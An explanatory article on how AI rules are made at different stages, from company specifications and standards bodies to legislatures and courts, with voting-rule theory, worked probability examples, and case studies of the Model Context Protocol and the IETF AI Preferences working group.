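# How AI rules are set, from technical standards to legislation and litigation, and how hard agreement is at each stage

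## The stages at which AI rules are set and how to compare them

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are requirements on how people build, test, sell or use AI systems. Company engineers, expert committees, parliaments, government agencies and courts all write them. The rules range from a file format that any developer may ignore to a statute that carries fines. Anyone who wants AI to be safer has to choose which of these institutions to work in. That choice depends on how hard it is to get people there to agree on a rule, and on how much effect the rule has once they agree.

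Each of these settings is a stage of rule-making, though rules often don't move through the stages in a fixed order. People who write about AI governance often picture a sequence in which an idea starts as an engineering document, becomes a standard and ends up as law that regulators and courts enforce. That sequence is a convenient way to lay out the stages.

### The six stages

A technical specification sets out how a technology must behave so that others can build on it. A single company can write one. Nobody has a legal duty to follow it, but a firm whose product has to work with everyone else's may have little choice. The legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025) give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running computations on its chips, in *Taking Standards Seriously*. CUDA became the industry standard because, for a time, developers could hardly train an advanced model without it.

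Formal standards come from standards bodies, organisations that write agreed specifications under formal rules on membership, comment and voting. Some standards fix a test method or a data format, and others describe how an organisation should manage risk. A joint committee of two international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has issued dozens on AI since 2017. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), a standard is a technical specification that a recognised body has adopted for repeated use and with which "compliance is not compulsory". (Lawyers also use "standard" for something close to the opposite, an open-ended test such as reasonableness that a judge applies after the event.)

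Company commitments are public promises by AI developers. The most detailed are safety frameworks, in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Codes of practice belong to the same stage, but the state is more involved in them. Companies and others negotiate a detailed text under a public authority, and companies may then sign it to show that they meet a legal duty. Both kinds of document bind only the companies that publish or sign them, and a promise without legal backing binds a company mainly through its reputation.

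Legislatures pass statutes, which bind everyone within their scope whether or not they agreed. The best-known AI statute is the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024. Regulators then use the powers legislatures have given them to write detailed regulations, publish guidance, open investigations and issue orders. A regulation covers a whole class of firms, while an order usually covers only the firm it names.

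Lawsuits produce judgments and settlements. A judgment binds the parties, and in common-law countries such as the United States it can also bind lower courts in later cases. Courts in negligence cases apply a duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Mueller and Yoo point out that a firm whose carelessly built AI system injures someone can already face a negligence claim, without any AI statute.

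### Voluntary and binding rules

Trade law draws the line between voluntary and binding rules sharply. ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022), from the American National Standards Institute, sets out the World Trade Organization's terms: a "standard" is voluntary and a "technical regulation" is mandatory, even if the two contain the same words. On that test the first three stages produce voluntary rules and the last three can produce binding ones. (Regulators also publish plenty of guidance that nobody has to follow.)

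In practice, the distinction between binding and non-binding rules is less clear. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, a study of agreements between states, describe bindingness as a matter of degree along three dimensions, which they take from earlier work in political science. Obligation is whether the parties have a formal legal duty, precision is how much room the wording leaves for interpretation, and delegation is whether a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and enforce the text. A treaty can be formally binding and yet so vague that each government does as it likes. Shaffer and Pollack concede that a judge still has to treat a document as either binding or not, but its negotiators can bargain over all three dimensions.

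Voluntary documents can also gain legal force after they are written. A court may treat a firm's compliance with a recognised standard as evidence, though not proof, that it took reasonable care. In the EU, if a company follows certain standards, the authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements those standards cover (a "presumption of conformity"). Marchant (2019) lists less direct routes in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. An insurer can make a risk-management programme a condition of cover, as some did for nanotechnology, and a government agency can pursue a company for deceptive business practices.

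Binding law can be weaker than it looks because some of its provisions may not apply yet. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions against treating every provision of the EU AI Act as already enforceable. After amendments in 2026, the duties for one group of high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

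### Two claims about the stages

The first common claim is that agreement gets harder as a rule moves from voluntary specification towards binding law. Much of the support for it comes from research on treaties. Shaffer and Pollack report the standard findings that non-binding agreements are easier and cheaper to negotiate, and that states bargain fiercely and at length when the result will bind them. This is plausible outside diplomacy too, because people fight harder over words that someone can later enforce against them. Marchant made a similar argument in 2019, that voluntary instruments for AI are quicker to adopt and revise because they can skip the procedures of government rulemaking.

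The pattern may not hold at every stage. Standards bodies usually work by consensus, which requires more agreement than the simple majority that decides many votes in a legislature. Mueller and Yoo favour private standards over government regulation, but they acknowledge that consensus gets harder to reach as more people take part, and that standards bodies recreate some of the procedural delays of government in order to look legitimate. Lawsuits fit the pattern even less well, because one claimant can start a case and a judge can decide it without the defendant's agreement.

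The second claim concerns leverage, meaning how far action at a stage can change what AI developers do. On this view, acting at an early stage takes little effort but has a weak effect, while acting at a late stage has a strong effect but is slow. Marchant calls unenforceability the "Achilles' heel" of voluntary rules, because conscientious firms comply but the others don't have to. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds the same weakness in the voluntary commitments of leading AI developers, who define safety, judge their own compliance and interpret the results while competing with rivals who may relax their own rules. Its verdict is "strained" rather than "failing", because the developers have some real capacity to correct themselves.

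*Beyond Training* (2026) makes a more detailed comparison, rating how well four governance scenarios would support a set of controls on AI models while they are running. Industry self-regulation comes out weakest. Of its twenty ratings, one marks it as a lever, twelve as supporting, four as irrelevant and three as blocking the control. The three blocked controls all need a trusted outsider to verify a developer's claims, and the self-regulation scenario by definition has no independent certifier. These ratings are the paper's judgements about hypothetical arrangements, so they explain why voluntary rules might fail but do not measure how often they do.

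The main counterargument is that early work continues to shape later rules. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, writing while the EU AI Act was still a proposal, argued that technical standards would become building blocks of AI regulation, because lawmakers like to borrow requirements that experts have already tested. If they are right, a weak document can lead to a strong one, and judging the early stage by its immediate effect underestimates its value. The claim that early work is cheap also needs qualifying, because large companies employ full-time standards specialists, and a charity that wants to keep up with them has to fund the same hours from a much smaller budget.

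### Why the order is not fixed

O'Keefe and his co-authors describe two routes to a legal safety requirement. In the United States, engineers in industry often converge on a good practice, then a private standards body writes it up, and a legislature or agency may later make it mandatory by citing the standard. In the EU, legislators more often pass a law in general terms and leave the detail to later standards, as they did with the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can request such standards and set a deadline.

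Agarwal and Nene (2025) base their whole model in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* on this second route. They put law at the top and work down through standards, assessment procedures and measuring tools to certification. The model gives a reasonable picture of how a legal duty becomes something an auditor can check, but it is less accurate as a history of how rules come about, since the standards often exist before anyone has drafted the law.

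Courts can also send a rule back to the legislature. If judges read a statute more narrowly than legislators intended, the legislature may have to amend it, and if they strike it down on constitutional grounds, the legislature has to start again or give up. The prospect of a later stage can affect an earlier one. Mueller and Yoo argue that the threat of regulation gives companies a reason to adopt stricter voluntary standards, in the hope of avoiding something worse. Sometimes the stages work against each other. Shaffer and Pollack show that governments unhappy with a binding agreement may promote a rival non-binding text in another forum to undermine it.

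### Four measures

Testing the two claims requires asking the same questions about every stage. The most basic question is who must agree, which depends on the veto players, meaning the people or bodies who must consent for a rule to pass, and the decision rule, meaning the share of participants who must consent. Formal labels can mislead, since "consensus" at ISO and IEC requires only that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, which is less than unanimity. Mueller and Yoo imagine a body where civil society groups make up 15% of participants and most of them object. The other 85% could still, in theory, declare consensus after a genuine effort to resolve the objections.

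The time a decision takes can be measured in several ways. For a standard or a law, the natural measure is the time from formal proposal to adoption, and for a lawsuit it is the time from filing to final ruling. The time until a rule takes effect can be much longer, as the dates for the AI Act's high-risk duties show. Revising a rule also takes time. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. Regulators can change that threshold only through a formal process, but a new training method can make it a poor guide to risk within months.

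The third measure, how often attempts succeed, is the hardest to get right. Parliaments keep records of failed bills, but a company that considers a safety commitment and drops it may leave no public trace, so the success rate of voluntary commitments will tend to look too high. There is also a selection problem. According to the research that Shaffer and Pollack review, states choose non-binding instruments partly because a subject is contentious or uncertain. If AI rule-makers do the same, the voluntary stages get more of the difficult subjects, and a raw comparison of success rates will understate how much easier it is to agree on a voluntary text. Adoption is also a weak test of success. In the 1990s the US government adopted an encryption standard, the Clipper Chip, that would have given law enforcement access to private communications. Hardly anyone used it, and the government abandoned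 it within a few years.

We can judge how binding the result is by obligation, precision and delegation, and by what happens to a developer who ignores the rule. This measure is closer to leverage than the others, but the two still differ, because a binding rule may require only what developers were already doing or may come too late to prevent harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) treats the choice between preventing harm and responding to it as a basic design question, and a lawsuit after a catastrophic harm is a poor substitute for preventing it.

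### Three kinds of agreement

"Agreement" covers three different things, and at any given stage one may be easier to reach than another. The first is agreement to act at all, which was missing in much of Europe in 2018. Marchant records that the European Commission's AI strategy of that April proposed no new regulatory measures, and that a report from the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK parliament, called blanket AI-specific regulation "inappropriate" at the time. The Lords recommended a voluntary code instead, and thought it might one day provide the basis for a statute.

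Once people want a rule, they have to agree on its text, which is easier when the text is vague. Two sides that disagree about how much testing is enough may both vote for "appropriate" testing, each expecting its own interpretation to be adopted. A quick agreement on wording can therefore mean that the negotiators have settled very little.

Questions that a law leaves open become disputes over its meaning after it is adopted. Agarwal and Nene observe that a law like the EU AI Act may require developers to assess a high-risk system for fairness without specifying the methods, benchmarks or tools. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that even the standards and the code of practice meant to fill in the Act leave AI providers considerable discretion over how to comply. It also finds that existing standards do not yet adequately reflect the characteristics of AI agents, which are systems that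 carry out tasks with some independence. Some of the argument over the Act therefore continues after the vote, among standards committees, company lawyers, regulators and eventually judges. The time they spend on it is part of the effort of agreeing on the law, even though it is recorded under other stages.

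## How voting rules, stakes and fallback outcomes make agreement hard or easy

How hard it is to agree on an AI rule depends partly on how many people have to consent, how much each of them could lose from the rule, and what happens if they fail to agree.

### Why groups accept less than unanimity

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists Buchanan and Tullock asked which voting rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing what the group would vote on. Suppose a decision needs the consent of K of the group's N members. The person choosing K faces two costs. External costs are the harm she expects from decisions that go against her. They fall as K rises and reach zero at unanimity, because she can then block anything that would hurt her. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of getting K people to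 agree, and they rise with K.

Decision-making costs rise most steeply near unanimity. When everyone must agree, a proposal's supporters can't replace a member who demands too much, so each member has a reason to hold out for a bigger share of the benefits. If the proposal needs only half the group, they can turn to someone else. The best rule for this person is the K with the lowest total of the two costs. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, treats decision-making costs as the only rational economic reason to accept less than unanimity. In this account, simple majority would have special status only if one of the two cost curves bent sharply at the halfway point, and Buchanan and Tullock put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that one does.

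The stakes of a decision affect its external costs. People whose rights or property a group could take away will accept slow bargaining in return for something close to a veto. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a zoning board that may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it changes the permitted use of a plot. A statute that could take an AI company's main product off the market is this kind of decision for the company, unlike a shared vocabulary for test results. We should therefore expect companies to demand more say as a text becomes more binding.

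The theory fits AI policy less well in other respects. It assumes that people choose the voting rule without knowing which side they will later be on, but a leading AI developer knows that safety rules will apply to it. The theory also considers only the burdens on members of the group. Requiring unanimity on a committee of developers protects every developer from unwanted rules, but it does not protect the public, which has no seat on the committee, from any harm their models might cause.

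### Veto players

A law usually has to get through several bodies, and the political scientist George Tsebelis built his theory of veto players around this fact. A veto player can be an institution, such as a president or a chamber of parliament, or a party whose votes a coalition government needs. A change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. The theory's main prediction, given in the textbook chapter *Veto Players*, is that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. An Independent Institute review of Tsebelis's book traces the point about the number of veto players to *The Calculus of Consent*.

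Adding a veto player can shrink the range of outcomes that every player would accept, but it changes nothing if the new player would accept everything the existing players can agree on. Counting the bodies that must approve a law can therefore exaggerate how hard the law is to pass. For the same reason, removing a veto player may do little to make agreement easier.

In the US Senate, for example, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate, a step called cloture, so a minority can block a bill (a "filibuster"). This requirement is the Senate's own rule, and senators can change it without the House of Representatives or the president (Williams, *The Senate Filibuster Is a Rule, Not a Federal Law*, 2026). The political scientist Jonathan Bernstein, quoted in Political Wire's *The End of the Filibuster* (2026), expects that a Democratic majority of 56 will find about one Republican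 willing to join it on most bills. That would give it about 57 votes, which is too few for cloture but, he thinks, enough to change the rule.

Even if the Senate ended the filibuster, the president could still veto bills. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members, according to *Senate Supermajority Explained* (Henderson, 2026). *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (Independent Voter News, 2026) suggests that, because of the veto, even a sweeping reform may have no effect until 2029. A bill that President Trump opposes needs more than the 60 Senate votes required for cloture, so the veto is the larger obstacle.

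Senators know which side they are on when they choose a voting rule. In August, Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) described Trump pressing Senate Republicans, then in the majority, to abolish the filibuster and pass a voter ID bill. By December, Democrats were considering five ways to change the filibuster. But a senator who expects to be in the minority again soon has a reason to leave the rule alone. That senator's position is closer to the uncertainty that Buchanan and Tullock had in mind.

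### The rules at each stage

The table compares the main decision rules. The thresholds for standards come from the rulebooks of ISO/IEC (2026) and their European counterparts, CEN-CENELEC (2026). Those for EU legislation come from *Qualified majority*, published by the Council of the EU, where national governments vote on EU laws. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical specifications.

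| Who decides | What they decide | Consent needed | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF working group | Internet specification | "Rough consensus", as judged by the chair | The group revises, postpones or drops the draft |
| ISO and IEC | International standard | Two thirds of votes from participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | The committee redrafts, publishes a lesser document or cancels |
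| CEN | European standard | 55% of votes cast, from countries with 65% of the voting members' population | The technical board decides what to do next |
| CENELEC | European electrotechnical standard | A simple majority of votes cast, and 71% of weighted votes | The technical board decides what to do next |
| Council of the EU | Most EU laws, with the European Parliament | 15 of 27 states with 65% of the EU's population, or all but three states | Existing law stays |
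| US Senate | Ending debate on most bills | 60 of 100 senators | The bill gets no final vote |
| US president | Signing a bill | One person, or two thirds of both houses to override | The bill fails |
| US state governor | Signing a state bill | One person, or in most states two thirds of both houses to override | The bill fails |
| Single trial judge | Legal questions in a lawsuit | One person | The judge must still rule for one side |
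| US federal appeal panel | Whether to overturn a ruling | Usually two of three judges | The lower court's ruling stands |

The voting thresholds for a European standard and a European law are very similar. CEN and the Council both require support from 55% of members and 65% of the population. The Council's test is a little stricter because it measures support against all member states, while CEN ignores abstentions. But a law is harder to pass mainly because it also needs the European Parliament's approval.

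The main voting thresholds don't always show who has the final say. When the European Commission requests a standard, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice, once for all members and once for a subgroup called "Blue-type" members. If the subgroup approves the standard, it passes even if the full membership votes no. If only the full membership approves it and the technical board can't reach a consensus, the subgroup's weighted vote decides. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* attributes this arrangement to a 2022 change in EU law.

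Under the ISO and IEC rule, the two-thirds test counts only national bodies that take an active part in the committee, while the limit on negative votes covers every national body that votes. If only active members vote, the limit means a draft needs three quarters in favour rather than two thirds. A committee that falls short can instead publish a technical specification, which has a lower status. This needs approval from two thirds of the active members who vote, with no separate limit on negative votes.

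At the IETF, the chair of a working group judges whether the group has properly considered and answered each objection. The chair doesn't count votes, because anyone can take part, so there is no membership to count and a company could pack any ballot with its own staff. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes a protocol with a hundred supporters and a few critics who warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In another example, an objector recruits a hundred colleagues who can't explain the objection, and the chair may go ahead with the support of a handful of experts.

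This largely solves the hold-out problem, since a person who keeps saying no can't stop the process once the group has answered the objection. It also gives the chair a lot of discretion. Under the IETF's existing guidance, 51% support is too little for rough consensus and 99% is more than enough. *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026), a draft that the IETF has not adopted, would delete these percentages because no percentage can determine whether a group has reached rough consensus. The method doesn't guarantee agreement, and one AI-related text has already failed at its last call, the final request for objections.

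Courts need the fewest people to agree. Buchanan and Tullock compare letting any individual act for everyone with appointing one person to do so. If any resident could order road repairs at the city's expense, people would order too many, because each would get the benefit and pay only part of the cost. A single road commissioner would do less damage. Litigation combines the two arrangements, because anyone can bring a claim but an appointed judge decides it.

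### A worked example

Suppose nine participants decide independently, each would accept a mild voluntary text with probability 0.9, and all nine must accept it. The chance of success is 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 0.39. Now suppose the text is binding and each participant would accept it with probability only 0.6, but a simple majority of five is enough. The chance of exactly k acceptances is C(9,k) × 0.6<sup>k</sup> × 0.4<sup>9−k</sup>, where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k participants from nine. Adding the chances for five to nine acceptances gives 0.73. If three such bodies must each approve the text, the chance falls to 0.73<sup>3</sup>, which is again 0.39.

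| Consent needed | Mild text (0.9 each) | Binding text (0.6 each) |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Seven of nine | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Five of nine | 0.999 | 0.73 |
| Five of nine in each of three bodies | 0.997 | 0.39 |

The seven-of-nine row shows the ISO and IEC rule for a vote among nine active members, since three votes against would exceed a quarter. Under any one voting rule, the binding text is less likely to pass than the mild one, as the common claim about law would suggest. But the voting rule matters just as much. A binding text that needs a majority in a single body is nearly twice as likely to pass as a mild text that needs unanimity. Whether a voluntary standard is easier to agree on than a law therefore depends on the voting rule and the number of bodies, as well as on how much people dislike the text.

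Group size also matters, and its effect depends on the voting rule. With 20 participants instead of nine, the probability of unanimity on the mild text drops to 0.12. The probability of a simple majority for the binding text rises with size, to about 0.98 with 101 voters, because a few unexpected refusals no longer change the result. Growth therefore makes consensus harder for a standards committee, as Mueller and Yoo concede, while a parliament can be large with little loss in its ability to agree.

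These figures are for a fixed text. In practice people amend it, and small concessions can have large effects. If an amendment raises each participant's chance of accepting the binding text from 0.6 to 0.7, the chance of passing all three bodies rises from 0.39 to 0.73, though the amendment may also remove the part that made the rule worth having.

The example also leaves out bargaining. Someone who would accept the mild text may refuse at first to get something in return, so unanimity can be harder to reach than 0.39 suggests. But bargaining can also help a proposal pass. Buchanan and Tullock cite the economist Knut Wicksell, who thought that some spending plans without majority support could pass almost unanimously if legislators divided the cost differently. IETF norms discourage this kind of deal. Resnick opposes "horse-trading", in which two people drop their objections to each other's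 proposals, because it leaves both technical problems unsolved. Legislators routinely trade votes this way, which is one reason they can pass laws that no single faction likes.

The least realistic assumption is that participants decide independently. Members of a party vote together, and delegates from rival AI companies may share a view on liability. If the three bodies always reached the same decision, for example because one party controlled all of them, the binding text would pass with probability 0.73 rather than 0.39. If all nine participants always voted the same way, the mild text would pass with probability 0.9. These figures illustrate Tsebelis's point that an extra veto player adds little difficulty when its preferences are similar to those of existing veto players.

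### Who gains when talks fail

Participants decide whether to accept a text by comparing it with the fallback outcome, which is what happens if they don't agree. For most proposed AI safety rules, the fallback is existing law, under which developers carry on as before. Opponents of a rule therefore don't need a majority, and delaying it is nearly as good for them as defeating it. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, a group should make a decision collectively only if doing so leaves its members better off than acting alone. The more harm they expect from doing nothing, the more bargaining is worthwhile.

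Deadlines in standards work tend to help opponents as well. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has spent more than 36 months on the work programme without reaching the approval stage, though a committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. This puts pressure on supporters of a standard to compromise, because anyone who would prefer no standard can wait for the project to be cancelled.

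Lawmakers can reverse this by passing a duty that starts on a fixed date unless they vote to change it. The EU AI Act set such dates for its duties on high-risk systems. As the original dates approached, those who wanted more time had to assemble a majority, because a deadlock would have brought the duties into force. They succeeded in 2026, helped by delays to supporting standards such as EN 18286, on quality management. The fallback helped those who wanted the duties on time, but it couldn't keep the dates in place once enough governments and members of parliament wanted to move them.

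The same fallback can suit some participants in a negotiation better than others. If several US states have AI laws, a deadlock in Congress leaves those laws in place. A developer that would prefer no regulation may then want a federal law that overrides the states (preemption), while an advocate of strict state laws may be content if Congress does nothing. In a lawsuit the fallback is a court ruling, so neither side can prevent an outcome by refusing to settle.

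### The threat of regulation

Governments can make a voluntary agreement more attractive by making the alternative worse. Political scientists call this the "shadow of hierarchy". In *European standardization in flux* (2026), Hennessy and Mügge apply the idea to AI standards, arguing that private rule-makers always work under the possibility of public intervention.

Suppose a voluntary testing standard would cost a developer $6 million and a statute would cost it $20 million. With no prospect of a statute, the developer has no financial reason to adopt the standard. If it believes that adoption would cut the chance of a statute by more than 30 percentage points, the standard is worth adopting, because 30% of $20 million is $6 million. Mueller and Yoo's argument that companies adopt stricter standards to head off regulation depends on this kind of judgement.

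The calculation looks worse for one firm among many. If a statute becomes less likely once most of the industry has adopted the standard, each developer would rather leave adoption to its competitors. The threat also has to be credible. A partisan federal AI bill is a weak threat until 2029, because most bills can't get the votes for cloture and the president could veto it. State legislatures, regulators and courts can still pose a stronger one. The rules for passing legislation therefore also affect the voluntary stages, because the harder it is to pass a law, the less companies need to offer to avoid one.

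In Europe, the Commission can put pressure on standards bodies more directly. Hennessy and Mügge point out that a government can withdraw authority it has delegated, attach conditions to its support or publicly question a body's legitimacy. They find that on AI the EU has gone further than usual by taking part in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. They warn that such interference could damage European standardisation's legitimacy, which is part of what makes the standards useful to the Commission.

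People who want strict rules have reason to be wary of this mechanism. It offers companies a way to avoid legislation, so it can produce a weak voluntary text in place of a strong law. Hennessy and Mügge call this "substitution". A modest standard that developers follow is better than a strict bill that had no chance of passing, but worse than one that was about to pass.

### Why success rates mislead

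Comparing how often each stage produces agreement is a poor way to test all this, because the stages don't receive the same disputes. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained the problem for litigation in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Most legal disputes settle, and those that reach trial are an unusual sample.

Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. If the claimant puts her chance of winning at 90% and the defendant puts it at 85%, she expects to net $80,000 at trial and he expects to lose $95,000, including costs. Both would expect to do better with any settlement between those figures. If she instead puts her chance at 70% and he puts it at 40%, she wants at least $60,000 and he will pay at most $50,000, so they go to court. Trials therefore come mostly from cases whose outcome is hard to predict. When both sides have equal amounts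 at stake, Priest and Klein's model implies that claimants' success rate at trial will tend towards one half, whichever side the law favours. We could therefore learn little from the win rate in AI lawsuits about how the courts would treat the disputes that settled.

The same thing can happen between a standards body and a legislature. Suppose that of 100 proposed rules, 60 are easy, with a 90% chance of agreement at either stage, and 40 are hard, with a 20% chance. The standards body settles 62 on average. Most of the remaining 38 are hard, so the legislature settles only about 12 of them, or 31%. Comparing the two rates can make agreement look twice as hard in the legislature, even though each rule has the same chance of agreement at either stage.

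This bias exaggerates the difficulty of the later stages. In Shaffer and Pollack's review, negotiators choose non-binding texts for the most contentious subjects, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. Nobody has measured which bias is larger for AI. It is safer to follow the same proposal from one stage to the next and look at who blocked it and what they gained. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the text usually changes along the way.

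## Technical specifications written by companies and internet engineers

A technical specification ought to be the easiest kind of AI rule to agree on, because one company can write it and nobody has to follow it. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to other software, in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were using it within about a year. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has found it much harder to agree on a signal that would let publishers say how AI may use their content. Its working group started in January 2025, and participants were still arguing over definitions in November 2026.

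### How MCP became a standard

An AI application needs a connection to other software to search a company's files or book a meeting. Without a shared protocol, developers have to build a separate connection for each pairing of application and tool, so six applications and 10,000 tools would need up to 60,000 connections. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each tool needs one "server" that any supporting application can use, and each application adds support for the protocol once. The same six applications and 10,000 tools then need only 10,006 pieces of software.

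Companies could therefore adopt MCP one at a time, without negotiating with each other. An application that supported it could use every existing server, and a server's developer could reach the users of every supporting application. Each new adopter made the protocol more useful to the next. Eventually, even a company that would have preferred a different design had more to gain from joining than from asking developers to build everything twice. At that point a specification is a de facto standard, which people follow because everyone else does, whether or not a standards body has approved it.

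Competitors still had reason to be wary of depending on a protocol that Anthropic controlled. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, created the Agentic AI Foundation, and Anthropic gave it the protocol. In its launch announcement, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers, and named Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that had adopted the protocol. The server count doesn't measure how many of them are used. The new foundation also took over AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a software project. OpenAI had released it in August 2025, and more than 60,000 open-source projects were already using it.

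Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, argues that neutral ownership made it possible for OpenAI and Anthropic to develop MCP Apps together. This extension, which lets tools show forms and dashboards inside a chat, came out on 26 January 2026, less than seven weeks after the foundation's launch. Nalley chairs the foundation's board, and the two companies built on existing software, so he may give the foundation too much credit.

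### Who decides on changes to MCP

The foundation has eight top-tier ("Platinum") members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has one seat on the Technical Committee, which sets the requirements for joining the foundation and reviews proposals from new projects. The committee meets every two weeks, and anyone may watch. By February 2026 the foundation had 146 members, but the smaller companies, researchers and consumer groups have no seats on the committee.

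Nalley describes the committee's job as admitting projects rather than editing MCP. The protocol's maintainers, who include Anthropic staff, work on changes through numbered proposals. In February the foundation had not yet finished the formal governance models that would set out how each project makes changes. Anyone who wanted a stricter security rule in MCP would have had to persuade the maintainers first.

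The board has also set up seven working groups. Four cover subjects close to AI safety: identity and trust, security and privacy, observability and traceability, and "governance, risk and regulatory alignment". The identity group, for example, is to work out how AI agents prove who they are and how to keep a human involved in what they do. Members of every tier can take part, but the groups can only make proposals to the board and the committee. Nalley reported strong attendance in the first week, but it is too early to judge the groups.

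### A security fix that came late

A security problem with MCP's handling of authorisation came to light after the protocol had spread. Many web services use OAuth, which lets a user give one application limited access to an account on another service without sharing a password. Developers normally register their application with the service beforehand so that the service can identify it. Advance registration doesn't work well for MCP, because its main attraction is that an application can connect to servers its developers have never heard of.

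As a result, attackers can trick users into granting access they never meant to give, according to Nalley. A maintainer from Anthropic explained the problem at a conference in October 2025, eleven months after MCP's release. One fix, proposal SEP-991, has each application publish a description of itself at a web address it controls. The address identifies the application, and a server can look it up to see which application is requesting access. The maintainers were also working on registries of trusted software and on tests of whether products follow the protocol.

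Nalley doesn't estimate how much work this would take, but if updating and testing each of 10,000 servers took one working day, the total would be about 45 years of work for one person. Shared software libraries would reduce that a lot. But some servers no longer have anyone maintaining them and may never get the update, so applications have to choose between refusing to connect to those servers and continuing to accept the weaker method.

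The openness that created the security problem also helped MCP become the standard. Requiring registration from the start would have made the protocol harder to adopt, and it might have lost out to a looser one, so it's not obvious that Anthropic should have done so.

### The IETF's AI Preferences group

Many publishers already had a basic way to keep AI companies away, a file called robots.txt that lists the parts of a website that crawlers (programs that copy web pages) should leave alone. But a publisher who wants to block AI training has to name each company's crawler in the file and keep those names up to date. A crawler may also collect pages for several purposes, and robots.txt has no standard way to allow one purpose and refuse another.

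In September 2024 the Internet Architecture Board, a sister body of the IETF, held a workshop on the problem. Nottingham and Krishnan (2025) describe the workshop in their *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* and now chair the AI Preferences working group, whose charter the IETF approved on 7 January 2025. The charter, on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, requires the group to define a vocabulary of preferences, specify how to attach them to content, and provide a method for reconciling conflicting preferences. It rules out work on technical enforcement, checking crawlers' identities and auditing AI training. The group had less than eight months, until the end of August 2025, to finish.

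The technology is simple. In the group's current draft, a site owner who wants pages to appear in search results but not be used for AI training can write "train-ai=n, search=y". If the owner states no preference about a use, the preference counts as unknown. If a photographer refuses training but the website showing the photograph allows it, the refusal takes precedence. Most of the dispute has been over what "training" and "search" mean.

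### The failed last call

In August 2025, after a meeting in London, the chairs thought there was reasonable consensus. Open Future (2026), a policy organisation whose Paul Keller co-edits the vocabulary, listed two open disputes. Participants disagreed about whether a single category should cover all automated uses, and whether to add one for "inference", meaning the use of content by a model that has already been trained.

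The chairs issued a last call in September, and several participants objected to the whole approach. In the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the chairs single out the point that AI is a technique rather than a purpose. Forbidding the use of AI is something like forbidding the use of the programming language Python. Search engines use AI at many steps, including ones users never see, so a ban on AI could also remove a site from ordinary search results. On 23 September the IETF moved both of the group's deadlines to August 2026.

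The group met again in Zürich in October and tried to define preferences by what users see. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) reports that a search company's representative confirmed there that ordinary search depends heavily on models trained on the pages in its index. A publisher who allowed search but refused all training would be asking for something search engines couldn't do. The new proposal therefore counted the training that search needs as part of search. Participants couldn't agree whether to call the category "search", and used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder.

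By November 2025 the group was "back to square one", according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated account that the IETF warns may contain errors. Participants failed to agree on the catch-all category, partly because it might cover screen readers and automatic captions. They also expected the editors to remove "AI output", a new category for content that AI systems use to answer users. The definitions have kept changing since.

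| Date | AI training | Search | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | All AI training, with generative AI as a sub-category | Search by trained systems | Catch-all for automated processing |
| October 2025 | Training or fine-tuning a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) | Results with a link and only word-for-word excerpts | "AI output" |
| December 2025 | Same as in October | Much the same, but no longer part of "AI output" | None |
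| April 2026 | Producing or refining any AI model | Excerpts no longer have to be word for word | "AI input" under discussion |
| August 2026 | Changing the parameters of a model used to generate content | Links, and excerpts that help users judge relevance, but no summaries | None |

The definition of training shows how easily a settled point can be reopened. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record an argument over whether the definition should cover simple models such as spam filters. Some participants wanted to include only models designed to generate content, but others worried that a developer could train a model for another purpose and later use it to generate content. A poll of the room favoured the broader definition, and the group agreed not to mention parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

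The August draft reversed both choices. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define training as changing the learned parameters of a model "that is used to generate synthetic content". This definition again excludes spam filters. It refers to how people use the model rather than what its developer designed it for, so it should still cover a repurposed model. But a developer may not know during training how others will use the model.

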